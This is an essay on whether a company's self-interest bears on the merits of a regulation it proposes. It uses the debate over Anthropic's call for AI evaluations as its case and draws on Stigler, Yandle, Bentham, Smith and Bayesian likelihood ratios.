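# Whether a firm's motives matter when judging the regulations it advocates

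## The dispute and its terms

Companies often fight regulation of their own business, but some ask for it. When one does, critics tend to reply that the company stands to gain, usually because the rule will burden its competitors more. Some people think the company's motives are irrelevant because a rule is equally good or bad whoever proposes it. Others think a company's interest in a rule is one of the better clues the public has to what the rule will do.

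In a recent case, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for his industry to slow down and for governments to make other leading developers admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. The columnist Erick Erickson replied within days in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford and a startup cannot, and that the plan looked like a bid for protection from competitors.

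### Judging a claim by its source

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as settling whether the claim is true. *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in Fallacy Files, an online catalogue of bad arguments, defines it to include endorsing an idea because of its past as well as condemning it. Erickson ended his column by disclosing that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written nearly all of it at his request. A reader who rejected the column for that reason would commit the genetic fallacy, and so would a reader who believed it because Anthropic's own product had argued against Anthropic. Whether audits burden a startup more than they burden Anthropic depends on what audits cost and who has to pay for them.

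A circumstantial ad hominem is an argument against a claim that points to the speaker's interests or situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists who produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving, yet the studies may be sound. The example shows that self-interest does not justify dismissing the studies, but it leaves open whether a regulator should check an industrialist's measurements more carefully than a university's, and most regulators would.

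Logicians disagree about whether "fallacy" is the right label. Textbooks typically class the circumstantial ad hominem as a fallacy on the ground that a speaker's motives are irrelevant to the merits of his position, a view Hitchcock disputes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. The logic course that includes Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* gives fallacious and nonfallacious examples of both kinds of argument. So calling Erickson's reply ad hominem is not enough to refute it. Much depends on what he infers from Anthropic's interest, and how strongly.

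### Rent-seeking and capture

Economists came to the same dispute by asking what companies want from the state. They use the term "rent-seeking" for gaining income through political favours instead of by producing something of value. A taxi owner is rent-seeking if he raises his income by persuading the city to stop issuing licences, which limits passengers' choice, but not if he wins more passengers by buying a better car.

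Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Erickson described a company that cannot repeal a law and so takes control of the officials who enforce it. Under this definition, a rule that companies wrote for themselves from the start is not capture. Carney (2026) rejected the term for this reason in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business does not need to capture regulations it created. The wider definition covers both cases.

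The classic source for the idea is the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler argued that an industry normally obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He started from the state's power to coerce, which even its most powerful citizens do not share, and listed four things an industry might want from the state: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary goods (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and price-fixing.

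Stigler gave most weight to control of entry. He estimated that American oil import quotas cost the country $5 billion or more a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well. He argued that refiners did not ask for the cash because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer, whereas a quota kept its value. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator of airlines, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since its creation in 1938. Erickson opened his column on AI with the same board.

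Stigler also had to explain why a democracy would put up with this. He argued that a quota or a licence takes a little from each of many people and gives a lot to a few. Most voters therefore have too little at stake to make learning about it worthwhile, while the industry gains enough to justify supplying a political party with votes and money. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, which plainly hurt the industries that bore them.

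Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits. In the early 1930s every American state had them, and the railways, which were losing business to trucks, influenced some of them. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and therefore competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed badly over long distances) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result supports his theory only in part, because one of the three factors was a public interest. He had included road quality because the public would worry about heavy trucks breaking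 up the roads.

Later readers have made a similar complaint about the theory as a whole. An assessment in ProMarket, published for the article's fiftieth anniversary, called its most famous line the leading example of a tendency to overclaim. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's work, accepted the insight but not in its absolute form. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he holds that a rule may do good on balance and still hamper competition. For example, the United States requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

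Peltzman's point matters for the argument over motives. A critic who shows that a rule will give big firms an advantage over small ones has found a real drawback, but he must still weigh it against what the rule achieves. Political favour also does not always go to the biggest firms. Under the oil quotas Stigler described, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

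### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory does not easily explain why many rules have sincere supporters who gain no money from them. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, included those supporters in his account. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review rules proposed by other agencies. He expected to teach regulators some economics but found that many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them.

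In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle bases his explanation on laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they gained customers when legal sellers had to close. Both groups got what they wanted, and regulators were content because a flat ban is easy to administer.

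In a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, some supporters back a rule on principle and others because they profit from it. Sixteen years after introducing the term, Yandle argued more generally in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. Neither group is enough alone, because the Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat, while the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on political influence. The Baptists also help after the law has passed by monitoring its enforcement for free.

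The bootleggers also care about details that the Baptists may hardly notice. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but never a ban on drinking it, since they want less competition and don't object to drinking.

Yandle offered this as a positive theory, meaning one that predicts what will happen without judging whether it should. It explains why rules pass and survive, whether or not they are good. In 1983 he was willing to suppose that a rule is worth at least what its supporters spend to get it, but he declined to assume that its value exceeds the total cost to winners, losers and regulators together. A rule could therefore do more good than harm, or the reverse.

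Yandle thought a great many regulations were bad, a view he reached by looking at their effects. One of his examples is the catalytic converter. It needed unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded, so some drivers used leaded to save money. This ruined their converters and caused more pollution than if the engines had been slightly modified instead. He developed the coalition theory afterwards, to explain why such rules persist.

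One of his later cases shows that the presence of a bootlegger settles little about a regulation's merits. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal action closed millions of acres of forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser lost the use of 320,000 acres of its own, but the restrictions also put more than five million acres of federal timberland out of reach of the whole industry, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit rose 81 percent, to $86.6 million. Those figures explain why a timber company might welcome the restrictions, but judging their merits would require knowing how they affected the owls and how much higher timber prices cost everyone else.

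Bootleggers may also be too common to serve as a warning sign. Yandle said in 1999 that once people know the theory, they see such coalitions everywhere. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a regulatory economist's review of experience under several administrations, found the phenomenon universal. If somebody stands to profit from nearly every rule that lasts, including the good ones, finding that a particular rule's backer stands to profit tells us little about the rule.

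### Three questions in one quarrel

People who argue about a company's motives for supporting a rule are usually arguing at once about whether the rule is good, whether the company's word can be trusted, and whether the company deserves praise or blame. Here, a rule is good on its merits if its benefits to the public exceed its costs, whoever proposed it.

Motives bear directly on praise and blame. The preacher and the bootlegger ask for the same law, and most of us think better of the preacher only because of his reasons for wanting it. Stigler saw little value in this sort of judgement. Many economists of his day denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, for favouring them, and he thought this made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He believed that blaming the commissioners drew attention away from the political support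 that made them act as they did. One can accept this as advice to reformers and still think a firm acts shabbily when it presents a bid for market share as public spirit.

A firm's motive affects how far its testimony should be trusted, but does not settle the question. Suppose the bootlegger testifies that Sunday drinking ruins families. He may well be right, but he would have said so whether or not it was true, so a legislator learns less from him than from a witness with nothing to gain. His motive matters most when the legislator has only his word to go on, and hardly matters if he brings figures for Sunday arrests that anyone can check.

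The replies to Amodei show that these questions can be answered separately. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, held that AI does need regulating but that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, its main rival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to an industry policing itself even if, as he was willing to suppose, Amodei's concern is genuine. Erickson moved between questions without marking the change. His remark that audits are a fixed cost is about the rule, and it would hold if a charity had proposed the audits. He was discussing the company when he noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and could use a cheap advantage over its rivals.

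The dispute is over whether a proposer's motive bears on the merits of a rule, and it is much older than AI. Adam Smith urged deep suspicion of laws that merchants propose, while Jeremy Bentham classed attacks on a proposer's motives as a political fallacy. The argument for ignoring motive is that a rule's effects follow from its text and its enforcement. A Sunday closing law, for example, shuts the same bars whether a preacher or a bootlegger proposed it, and its effects on drinking, crime and trade don't depend on who did.

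The case for considering motive begins with the limits on what people can find out about a rule. Stigler's voter cannot reasonably study every quota and licence, and a legislator with little time to read a long bill is not much better placed. For them, who wants a rule may be the easiest evidence to get about what it will do. Yandle's observation about details strengthens the point, because a firm that helps to write a rule can choose the version that makes it money, such as a ban on selling alcohol instead of a ban on drinking it. A patient reader could find that motive in the text without knowing anything about the firm, but one who knows what the firm wants will have a better idea of where to look.

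## When the source of a proposal bears on its merits

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, came to the question of motives as a frustrated reformer. Schofield (2008), in *How Politicians Mislead Us*, explains that Bentham saw little progress in reforming the country's laws and political institutions and wondered how bad arguments could defeat good measures. He classified the bad arguments that members of Parliament used and decided that their common feature was irrelevance. A friend edited his unfinished papers into *The Book of Fallacies*, published in 1824.

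### Bentham's case against judging by motive

In one family of these arguments, a speaker attacks the proposer instead of the measure. He argues that the measure is bad because the proposer has a secret design, a bad character or a bad motive, or because the proposer once argued the opposite, keeps bad company, or shares a label such as "Catholic" with people who did harm centuries ago. Bentham objected that this works almost as well against the best measures as against the worst. Any 658 people (the number of seats in the Commons at the time) will include some scoundrels, and a good measure does not become bad when one of them votes for it.

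Bentham pointed out that nobody can see into another person's mind, and that it would be absurd to reject a beneficial measure because of its author's motives. He also denied that any kind of motive is bad in itself, since he took a motive to be the expectation of some pleasure or of escape from some pain, both of which are good. *A Table of the Springs of Action* compares self-interest to the mainspring of a watch and motives such as sympathy to the regulator, which holds the movement in check. A watchmaker who used only regulators because they are the nicer part would have a watch that did not go. The proposer's private gain might even count in a measure's favour, since the public's advantage is the sum of the advantages of private people, including the proposer.

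These reasons are not equally strong. The objection that motives are hidden works against anyone who claims to know why a company wants a rule, but a critic can talk about the company's interest instead. In Stigler's example, anyone could estimate what an import quota was worth to the oil refiners without knowing their motives. The point about private gain holds only if the gain does not come at someone else's expense. Bentham assumed that the measure was not harmful, which is what a legislator is trying to find out. He therefore shows that a motive cannot make a good rule bad, but leaves open whether it can help anyone tell good rules from bad ones.

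His warning about steering is harder to answer. He wrote that anyone who rejects whatever a bad man supports puts himself in that man's power, because the bad man can defeat a good measure by supporting it and pass a bad one by attacking it. In his metaphor, "you miss the harbour, because he has steered into it". A company that feared a rule could turn such people against the rule by praising it in public.

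The *Table* adds that people make the same mistake in both directions, concluding that a measure should fail because its supporters have bad motives or that it should pass because its opponents do. Most rules for business have interested parties on both sides. The railways stood to gain from Texas's limits on truck weights and the truckers stood to lose, so someone who reasoned from motives alone would have had to conclude that Texas should both adopt and reject the limits.

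Sometimes a critic concedes that a proposal is harmless but argues that the company plans to follow it with something worse. Such critics seldom show more than the company's intent, though Bentham held that they must also show that the later measure would pass, that it would be bad, and that it would not pass without the current one.

### Smith on laws that merchants propose

Adam Smith gave what sounds like the opposite advice in the *Conclusion of the Chapter* that ends the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he wrote that a law proposed by merchants deserves "the most suspicious attention". He divided society into people who live by rent, by wages and by profit. He thought that landlords and labourers do well when the country does well, although landlords are too idle to understand public questions and labourers have no time to study them. People who live by profit understand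 their own business thoroughly, but their interest does not follow the country's in the same way, because Smith believed that the rate of profit was low in rich countries, high in poor ones and highest in those heading for ruin.

Smith thought that merchants had often deceived the public. They knew their own interest so well, he wrote, that they had persuaded landowners to give up theirs, and the landowners did so from "a very simple but honest conviction" that the merchants' interest was the public's. But he thought that even a merchant who speaks with complete candour is a better judge of his own branch of trade than of the public good, because he is usually thinking about his trade.

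Smith recommends that a legislature adopt a law proposed by merchants only after long and careful examination, which is different from refusing it. Bentham says not to reject a measure because of its proposer's motives, and tells critics to show what is wrong with the measure. A legislator can follow both by examining the proposal more closely when merchants stand to gain from it, then basing her vote on what she finds.

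Smith and Bentham could still disagree about how long to examine a proposal. A legislature that examines a proposal forever has in effect rejected it, and Bentham devoted a whole part of his book to fallacies of delay, including the plea to wait a little because now is not the time. Smith set no limit on the examination he wanted. Anyone who quotes him against a rule should be able to say what evidence would be enough.

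Smith also told the examiner to check whether a proposal widens the market or narrows the competition, since he thought merchants always want both. He argued that the public often benefits from a wider market, but that narrower competition "must always be against" the public interest because it lets dealers raise their profits at everyone else's expense. "Always" is too strong when a rule also has other effects, as drug approval does in Peltzman's example. Still, Smith was right to ask how a merchant would gain from a law as well as whether he would.

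### Unreliable and anti-reliable sources

In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) worked out when the origin of a belief bears on its truth. He describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Inferring from this that her position is wrong would be a fallacy. If the position had cost her donations instead, people might admire her courage, but inferring that she must be right would also be a fallacy.

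Other origins do matter. Klement sets out argument schemes that reason from how someone came to hold a belief to whether it is true. The table lists the basic schemes and the haphazard case, in which the belief's origin supports no conclusion about its truth.

| Where the belief came from | What follows | Klement's example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that makes it true | It is true | The cat on the mat causes someone to believe that it is there |
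| A reliable process | It is probably true | Someone with good eyesight looks at a nearby object in daylight |
| A random or haphazard process | Nothing either way | Someone asks a magic eight-ball, or believes what he wishes were true |
| An anti-reliable process | It is probably false | A teenager believes the opposite of whatever his parents believe |
| A fact that makes it false | It is false | Mirrors make a cat under the mat appear to be on it |

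A magic eight-ball is a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, so it is right about half the time. Learning that a friend got his opinion from one removes a reason to agree with him without giving a reason to disagree. Similarly, if a company would endorse any rule that raised its profits, whether or not the rule benefited the public, its endorsement is no evidence of the rule's merits, and the rule may still be excellent.

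A critic who counts the endorsement against the rule has to show that the company is an anti-reliable source, one that is wrong more often than right. Strictly, the critic has to show that it endorses bad rules more readily than good ones. Klement thought that such sources were rare and that people could seldom make a plausible case that they had found one. His own examples are strained. One is an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction, but such a prediction would be unlikely to come true whoever made it.

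Bentham had already described a more convincing case. In his chapter on authority, he says an opinion deserves more weight when its holder has better means and stronger motives for getting it right. But if the holder has a "sinister interest", meaning one opposed to the community's, the opinion's weight becomes "in the mathematical sense negative", and it counts as a reason for the opposite view. His examples are ministers of state on official salaries, and lawyers on whether the law should be quick, cheap and easy to understand. An advocate's profit grows with the expense of a lawsuit, and much of that expense comes from delay and complication.

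The advocate is anti-reliable because he gains from the law's faults. A company is in the same position when a rule does little except enrich it at the public's expense. Oil import quotas come close, because they paid refiners by making the whole country pay more for oil. At the other extreme, a company may want compulsory testing in its industry because customers will then trust the product. The tests help it only if they work, so its interest aligns with the public's. Many rules would help a company whether or not they worked, for example because they cost its smaller rivals more than they cost it. The company's endorsement of such a rule is merely unreliable and leaves open whether the rule is good.

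Outright anti-reliability, where a company's support for a proposal is evidence against it, is probably uncommon among public proposals. A company needs a reason it can give openly, and Yandle's "bootleggers", who back regulation for profit, do best when they join a cause that already has sincere supporters. Anti-reliability may be more common in the detailed provisions, such as when a company asks for an exemption that only it will use.

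Klement's more elaborate schemes deal with beliefs whose origin nobody has observed. In these schemes, one infers that a belief is true from the best explanation of why people hold it. Nearly everyone believes that there are physical objects, for instance, and perhaps the best explanation is that physical objects cause the belief, in which case it is true. People who defend a company's proposal often reason the same way. They argue that the company knows its industry better than anyone, that the best explanation of its request for regulation is that it has seen a danger, and that the danger is therefore real.

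Klement shows that one can answer such an argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. Pointing out that the company stands to gain can provide one. This looks like a textbook fallacy but isn't one here, because the original argument was itself about why the company holds its view. The reply defeats only that argument, though. The danger may still be real, and the company's supporters can look for other evidence of it.

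Much of the dispute over companies that ask to be regulated concerns when the source of a proposal bears on its merits. Bentham held that a man's testimony is weakest in his own favour and strongest against himself. A company that asks for a costly duty seems to deserve extra credit on this principle, because it is speaking against its own interest. Critics reply that the duty is no sacrifice if it costs the company ten million dollars but puts its rivals out of business. Which side is right depends on what the duty would cost everyone in the industry, and an outsider can estimate that without judging the company's sincerity.

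### Argument and testimony

Legislators can check an argument for a regulation without trusting whoever makes it. Suppose a maker of steam boilers asks a legislature to require yearly inspections. It may argue that a certain number of boilers exploded last year, that inspectors find most cracks in time, and that an inspection costs less than the damage it prevents. Legislators can compare each of these premises with accident records and inspectors' bills without considering the maker's motives. But the maker may also say that its engineers have seen something worrying in the workshop. This testimony supports the proposal only as far as legislators trust the maker.

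Bentham wrote that people without training in medicine, chemistry or the art of war can do no better than defer to a professional. He considered it a fallacy to cite an authority when the hearers could have followed the relevant arguments themselves, and thought the fallacy was at its worst when the authority had an interest opposed to the public's.

Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, writes that when people have to rely on a speaker's word, they need the speaker to be competent in the subject, sincere, and fair to the evidence on the other side. A conflict of interest lowers the credit the speaker deserves but does not make the claim false, so it is sensible to look for corroboration before accepting it. The boiler maker is certainly competent and may well be sincere. It is most likely to fall short on fairness, because a company that would profit from inspections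 has had little reason to look for evidence that they are useless.

Arguments don't depend on the speaker's credibility in this way. A valid syllogism is valid no matter who states it, and Aikin says the whole purpose of giving an argument is to spare hearers from relying on the speaker's word. But he makes exceptions that cover most of what companies say about regulation. A long chain of technical reasoning may look more rigorous than it is, and a hearer who cannot follow every step is still relying on the speaker's word.

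New information can also defeat most practical arguments. Young people carrying book bags on a campus are probably students, but probably not if they are wearing visitor badges. The boiler maker could be right about every fact it mentions and still leave out that inspectors miss the cracks that cause the worst explosions.

Aikin's last exception concerns who is harmed by a mistake. Some advocates gain if a policy passes, whether or not it works, and will not suffer if it fails. They may settle for a plausible case when the people whose lives depend on the policy need a stronger one.

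In practice, most proposals mix argument with testimony, because a company's premises often rest on internal tests, incident reports and cost estimates that outsiders cannot see. If the company publishes this evidence, or someone without a stake repeats the tests, legislators need to rely much less on its word and have much less reason to discuss its motives.

Bentham noticed that a poor argument from an interested party is evidence against what that party proposes. A company with much to gain from a regulation has the best means of finding good arguments for it and the strongest reason to use them. If the company offers only weak or irrelevant arguments, there are probably no good ones. On this view, a company's high stake is a reason to listen to it carefully, and to count it against the proposal if the company cannot make a good case.

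Aikin warns that people tend to find a speaker's character relevant when the speaker is an opponent and irrelevant when he is an ally. He describes an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, and some of them also saw hostile comments attached to it. Readers who already had a view became more extreme if they had seen the comments. He advises leaving the speaker out of the argument whenever other evidence is available.

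### Lewis and Boudry on explaining beliefs away

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, wanted a stricter rule. In a 1941 essay, excerpted in Futility Closet (2023), he imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking could study Lewis's psychology for years without learning whether he is right. The only way to find out is to work through the sum. If the sum is wrong, the critic may then ask what led Lewis astray.

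Lewis called the opposite habit Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father defend a theorem about triangles and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He concluded that instead of refuting an opponent, one can assume he is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. In a later passage of the essay, quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis accuses the Bulverist of claiming reasons for his own beliefs while allowing his opponent only causes. A lobbyist does this when he says his rivals support a rule for profit but he opposes it because of the evidence.

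The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry argues that the origin of a belief is often a good reason to accept or reject it. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), he imagines a friend who says that the CIA is tapping his phone. Once we learn that the friend has persecutory delusions, we stop taking the claim seriously, even though it could still be true.

Boudry makes an exception for beliefs that have strong independent evidence. He writes that Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and that the tobacco industry later brought this up when Western countries considered their own bans. The argument was worthless because the evidence that smoking is harmful does not depend on who first acted on it, not because the industry had an obvious interest in using the argument.

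In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, Boudry says it is invalid to conclude that a drug study is flawed because the drug's maker funded it, but reasonable to take the results with a large grain of salt. He thinks people nearly always mean the reasonable version. This is an example of a dilemma that Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci had earlier named the Fallacy Fork. If logicians define a fallacy strictly, almost nobody commits it, but if they define it loosely, the definition includes a good deal of sound reasoning.

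Lewis's and Boudry's examples differ in the evidence available to the hearer. Anyone can add up the accounts in Lewis's example, but in Boudry's the friend's word was the only evidence of a phone tap. Boudry's best reply to Lewis is therefore that sometimes the hearer can't check a claim directly and can only judge it by considering its source.

Lewis's side also has a good reply, which is that an explanation of someone's belief is itself a claim that needs evidence. Bentham remarked that people seldom have trouble finding a plausible ground for a charge of bad motive. The friend's delusions are a matter of diagnosis, but "he says that because he profits" is often a guess. In 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a standard for such cases while criticising a different argument of Lewis's. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, reports her view that we should doubt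 a thought only when we know it had a particular cause notorious for producing unreasonable beliefs, not merely because it had natural causes. By that standard, a critic of an industry would have to point to its record on similar claims, since every industry makes money.

A critic on the sceptics' blog The NESS (2017) thought Boudry had overlooked how people make bad arguments. In his experience, they qualify an argument just enough to make it sound reasonable, but it is still a blatant fallacy. This can easily happen in discussions of regulatory capture. Someone says only that a company's support for a bill "raises questions", then a paragraph later treats those questions as answered.

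### Testing the sentence

A reader can disregard the word "only" in the sentence "they only want this because it helps them". It means that the company has no other motive, which an outsider can rarely know and a legislator rarely needs to know. The remaining claim is that the rule would help the company, and a reader can check that by looking at costs, prices and competitors.

People who object to a company's motives for advocating a rule usually leave their conclusion unstated. If they mean that the rule is bad, they have to show that the company would gain from some fault in it, and they can then argue from the fault without mentioning the company. If they mean that we should not take the company's word for it, they have a good point wherever the case for the rule depends on the company's word. We can check this by setting aside every premise that only the company can vouch for and seeing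 whether the rest still supports the rule. If they mean that we should read the details closely, they are repeating Adam Smith's advice, which is nearly always sound. If they mean that the company deserves no thanks, they are judging the company, which has no bearing on whether the rule is good.

Suppose the boiler maker's products would pass inspection easily and a cheaper rival's would fail. Inspections would help the maker, but they might also be a good idea, since a dangerous boiler ought to fail. Legislators can set aside the engineers' private worries and still weigh the accident records and the inspectors' fees. If these show that inspections prevent enough explosions to justify the cost, the maker's interest doesn't change the case for them. If the case fails without the engineers' worries, legislators have been relying on an interested witness and should ask to see the workshop reports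 before they vote. They should also remember that the rival, who says inspections are a waste of money, would save money without them.

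## How much a firm's support should change a judgement

A legislator may have to vote before the boiler maker lets anyone see its workshop reports, so she has to decide how much the maker's support should count. She can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. The calculation uses three probabilities: that of the claim before she learned of the maker's support, that of the maker supporting it if the claim were true, and that of the maker supporting it if the claim were false.

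The second number divided by the third is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, used the ratio to explain why the same words deserve different weight from different speakers. A claim becomes more likely when a truthful person makes it and less likely when a known liar does.

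We can also use the likelihood ratio to test for fallacies. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* that most fallacies are failures of relevance, and that the ratio measures relevance. So "they only want this because it helps them" is fallacious when the firm's support has a ratio near 1 and the critic treats it as a strong reason to reject the rule.

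### Three firms that back the same rule

Suppose the legislator thinks a proposed rule is as likely to be good on its merits as not, a probability of 0.50. Then a firm announces its support. How much this should change her judgement depends on how often such a firm backs good rules and how often it backs bad ones.

Firm A would profit from the rule whether the rule is good or bad, perhaps because it sells equipment that the rule would make compulsory and would earn the same even if the equipment protected nobody. It backs the rule with probability 0.9 in either case.

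Firm B gains when the public gains. Perhaps customers avoid its products because they fear accidents, so only a rule that prevents accidents will help its sales. The firm backs a good rule with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2.

Firm C gains by excluding rivals, and rules that exclude rivals effectively tend to be bad. The firm backs a good rule with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.8.

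The calculation is easiest in odds. The legislator starts at odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by the firm's ratio. Firm A's ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same. Firm B's ratio of 4 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.80. Firm C's ratio of 0.5 makes them 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33. The last column of the table adds some direct evidence about the rule.

| Firm | Backs a good rule | Backs a bad rule | Likelihood ratio | Belief after its support | Belief after direct evidence as well |
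|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, profits either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B, gains when the public gains | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| C, gains by excluding rivals | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

All three firms stand to profit, so pointing out only that a firm would profit doesn't show whether belief should rise to 0.80 or fall to 0.33. To show that, a critic has to explain how the firm would profit.

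If he can, his remark may matter a great deal. A legislator who had taken the firm for a B and learns that it is a C should lower her probability from 0.80 to 0.33. If she learns that it is an A, she should return to 0.50. Only support from Firm C, a mildly anti-reliable source, should take her below 0.50.

A firm's silence is also evidence if the firm normally takes a position. Firm C stays silent with probability 0.6 when the rule is good and 0.2 when it is bad, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her belief that the rule is good to 0.75. Firm B's silence lowers her belief to 0.20, and Firm A's leaves it unchanged.

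The legislator's initial belief about the rule matters as much as which firm supports it. If she had first put the probability that the rule was good at 0.1, Firm B's support would have raised it to 0.31. Two people can agree about a firm's motives and how much weight its support deserves, and still disagree about the rule because their initial beliefs differed.

### When direct evidence makes the motive irrelevant

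Now suppose that independent researchers evaluate the same rule in a neighbouring state, and their result is 20 times as likely if the rule is good as if it is bad. The legislator multiplies her odds by 20, which gives 20 to 1 with Firm A's support, 80 to 1 with Firm B's and 10 to 1 with Firm C's. Her belief that the rule is good is then 0.95, 0.99 or 0.91. The identity of the firm now changes her belief by at most 0.08, compared with almost 0.5 before the evaluation.

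Even that may be too much, because multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the firm's support gives the legislator information that the evaluation does not. Firm C's support counted against the rule because it suggested that the rule would drive out small competitors. If the researchers had already counted the firms that closed and the prices that rose, and found that the benefits were larger, she would be counting the same harm twice if she marked the rule down again because of who backed it.

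Philosophers call this screening off, meaning that once she knows one fact, another adds no information. Once she has the evaluation, Firm C's support is equally probable whether the rule is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of Firm B's support if it was based on the fall in accidents that the researchers measured. All three beliefs are then 0.95.

If the researchers counted only accidents, Firm C's support is still evidence about the harm to competition, and 0.91 is closer to the right figure. Anyone who brings up a firm's motive after a good study has appeared is in effect claiming that the study missed something. They can usually say what it missed, and others can then measure it.

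Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, give one example where existing evidence makes the speaker's character irrelevant and one where it does not. Pointing out that a doctor smokes is no answer to her advice to stop smoking, because everyone already knows that smoking is harmful. But when a woman urges an acquaintance to invest in her company, pointing out that she is a sociopath is a good answer, because the acquaintance has no inside knowledge of the company.

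By the same arithmetic, if the legislator has evidence with a ratio of 20, only support from a firm 20 times as likely to back a bad rule as a good one would bring her back to even odds. Almost no firm has motives that bad. If her evidence had a ratio of 2, support from Firm C would be enough.

### An opponent who would lose money under any rule

The boiler maker's rival has the opposite incentive to Firm A, because its cheap boilers would fail an inspection. It would lose money under any inspection rule, so it opposes a good rule and a bad rule with the same probability, 0.9. Its opposition therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the legislator's probability that the rule is good at 0.50. The evaluation raises that probability to 0.95, whatever position the rival takes.

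If Firm A campaigns for the rule and the rival campaigns against it, the legislator multiplies their ratios, 1 and 1, and stays at 0.50, whichever firm spends more. A legislator who ignored Firm A because of its profits but gave the rival's opposition a ratio of 0.25 would end up at 0.20, only because she had examined one side's interests and not the other's.

When a firm that usually opposes rules supports one, its support can be strong evidence that the rule is good. Suppose a rival opposes 99 percent of bad rules and 90 percent of good ones. Its opposition has a likelihood ratio of about 0.91, which lowers belief that a rule is good only from 0.5 to 0.48. Its support, which it gives to 10 percent of good rules and 1 percent of bad ones, has a ratio of 10 and raises belief from 0.5 to 0.91. This fits Bentham's view that testimony is strongest when it goes against the speaker's own interest.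 The figures apply only if the rule really would cost the rival money, and the firm may have found a way to profit from it that outsiders have not noticed.

### Two theories of interested advice

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm's statements have a fixed error, but real firms choose what to say, knowing that listeners will make allowances. Economists have two main theories of what listeners can learn from such statements, one for claims the listener can check and one for claims she can't.

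In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver. She cannot check his advice, and her decision affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that if the two have different interests, the sender will not report exactly what he knows. He divides the possible facts into bands and reports only which band the truth falls in.

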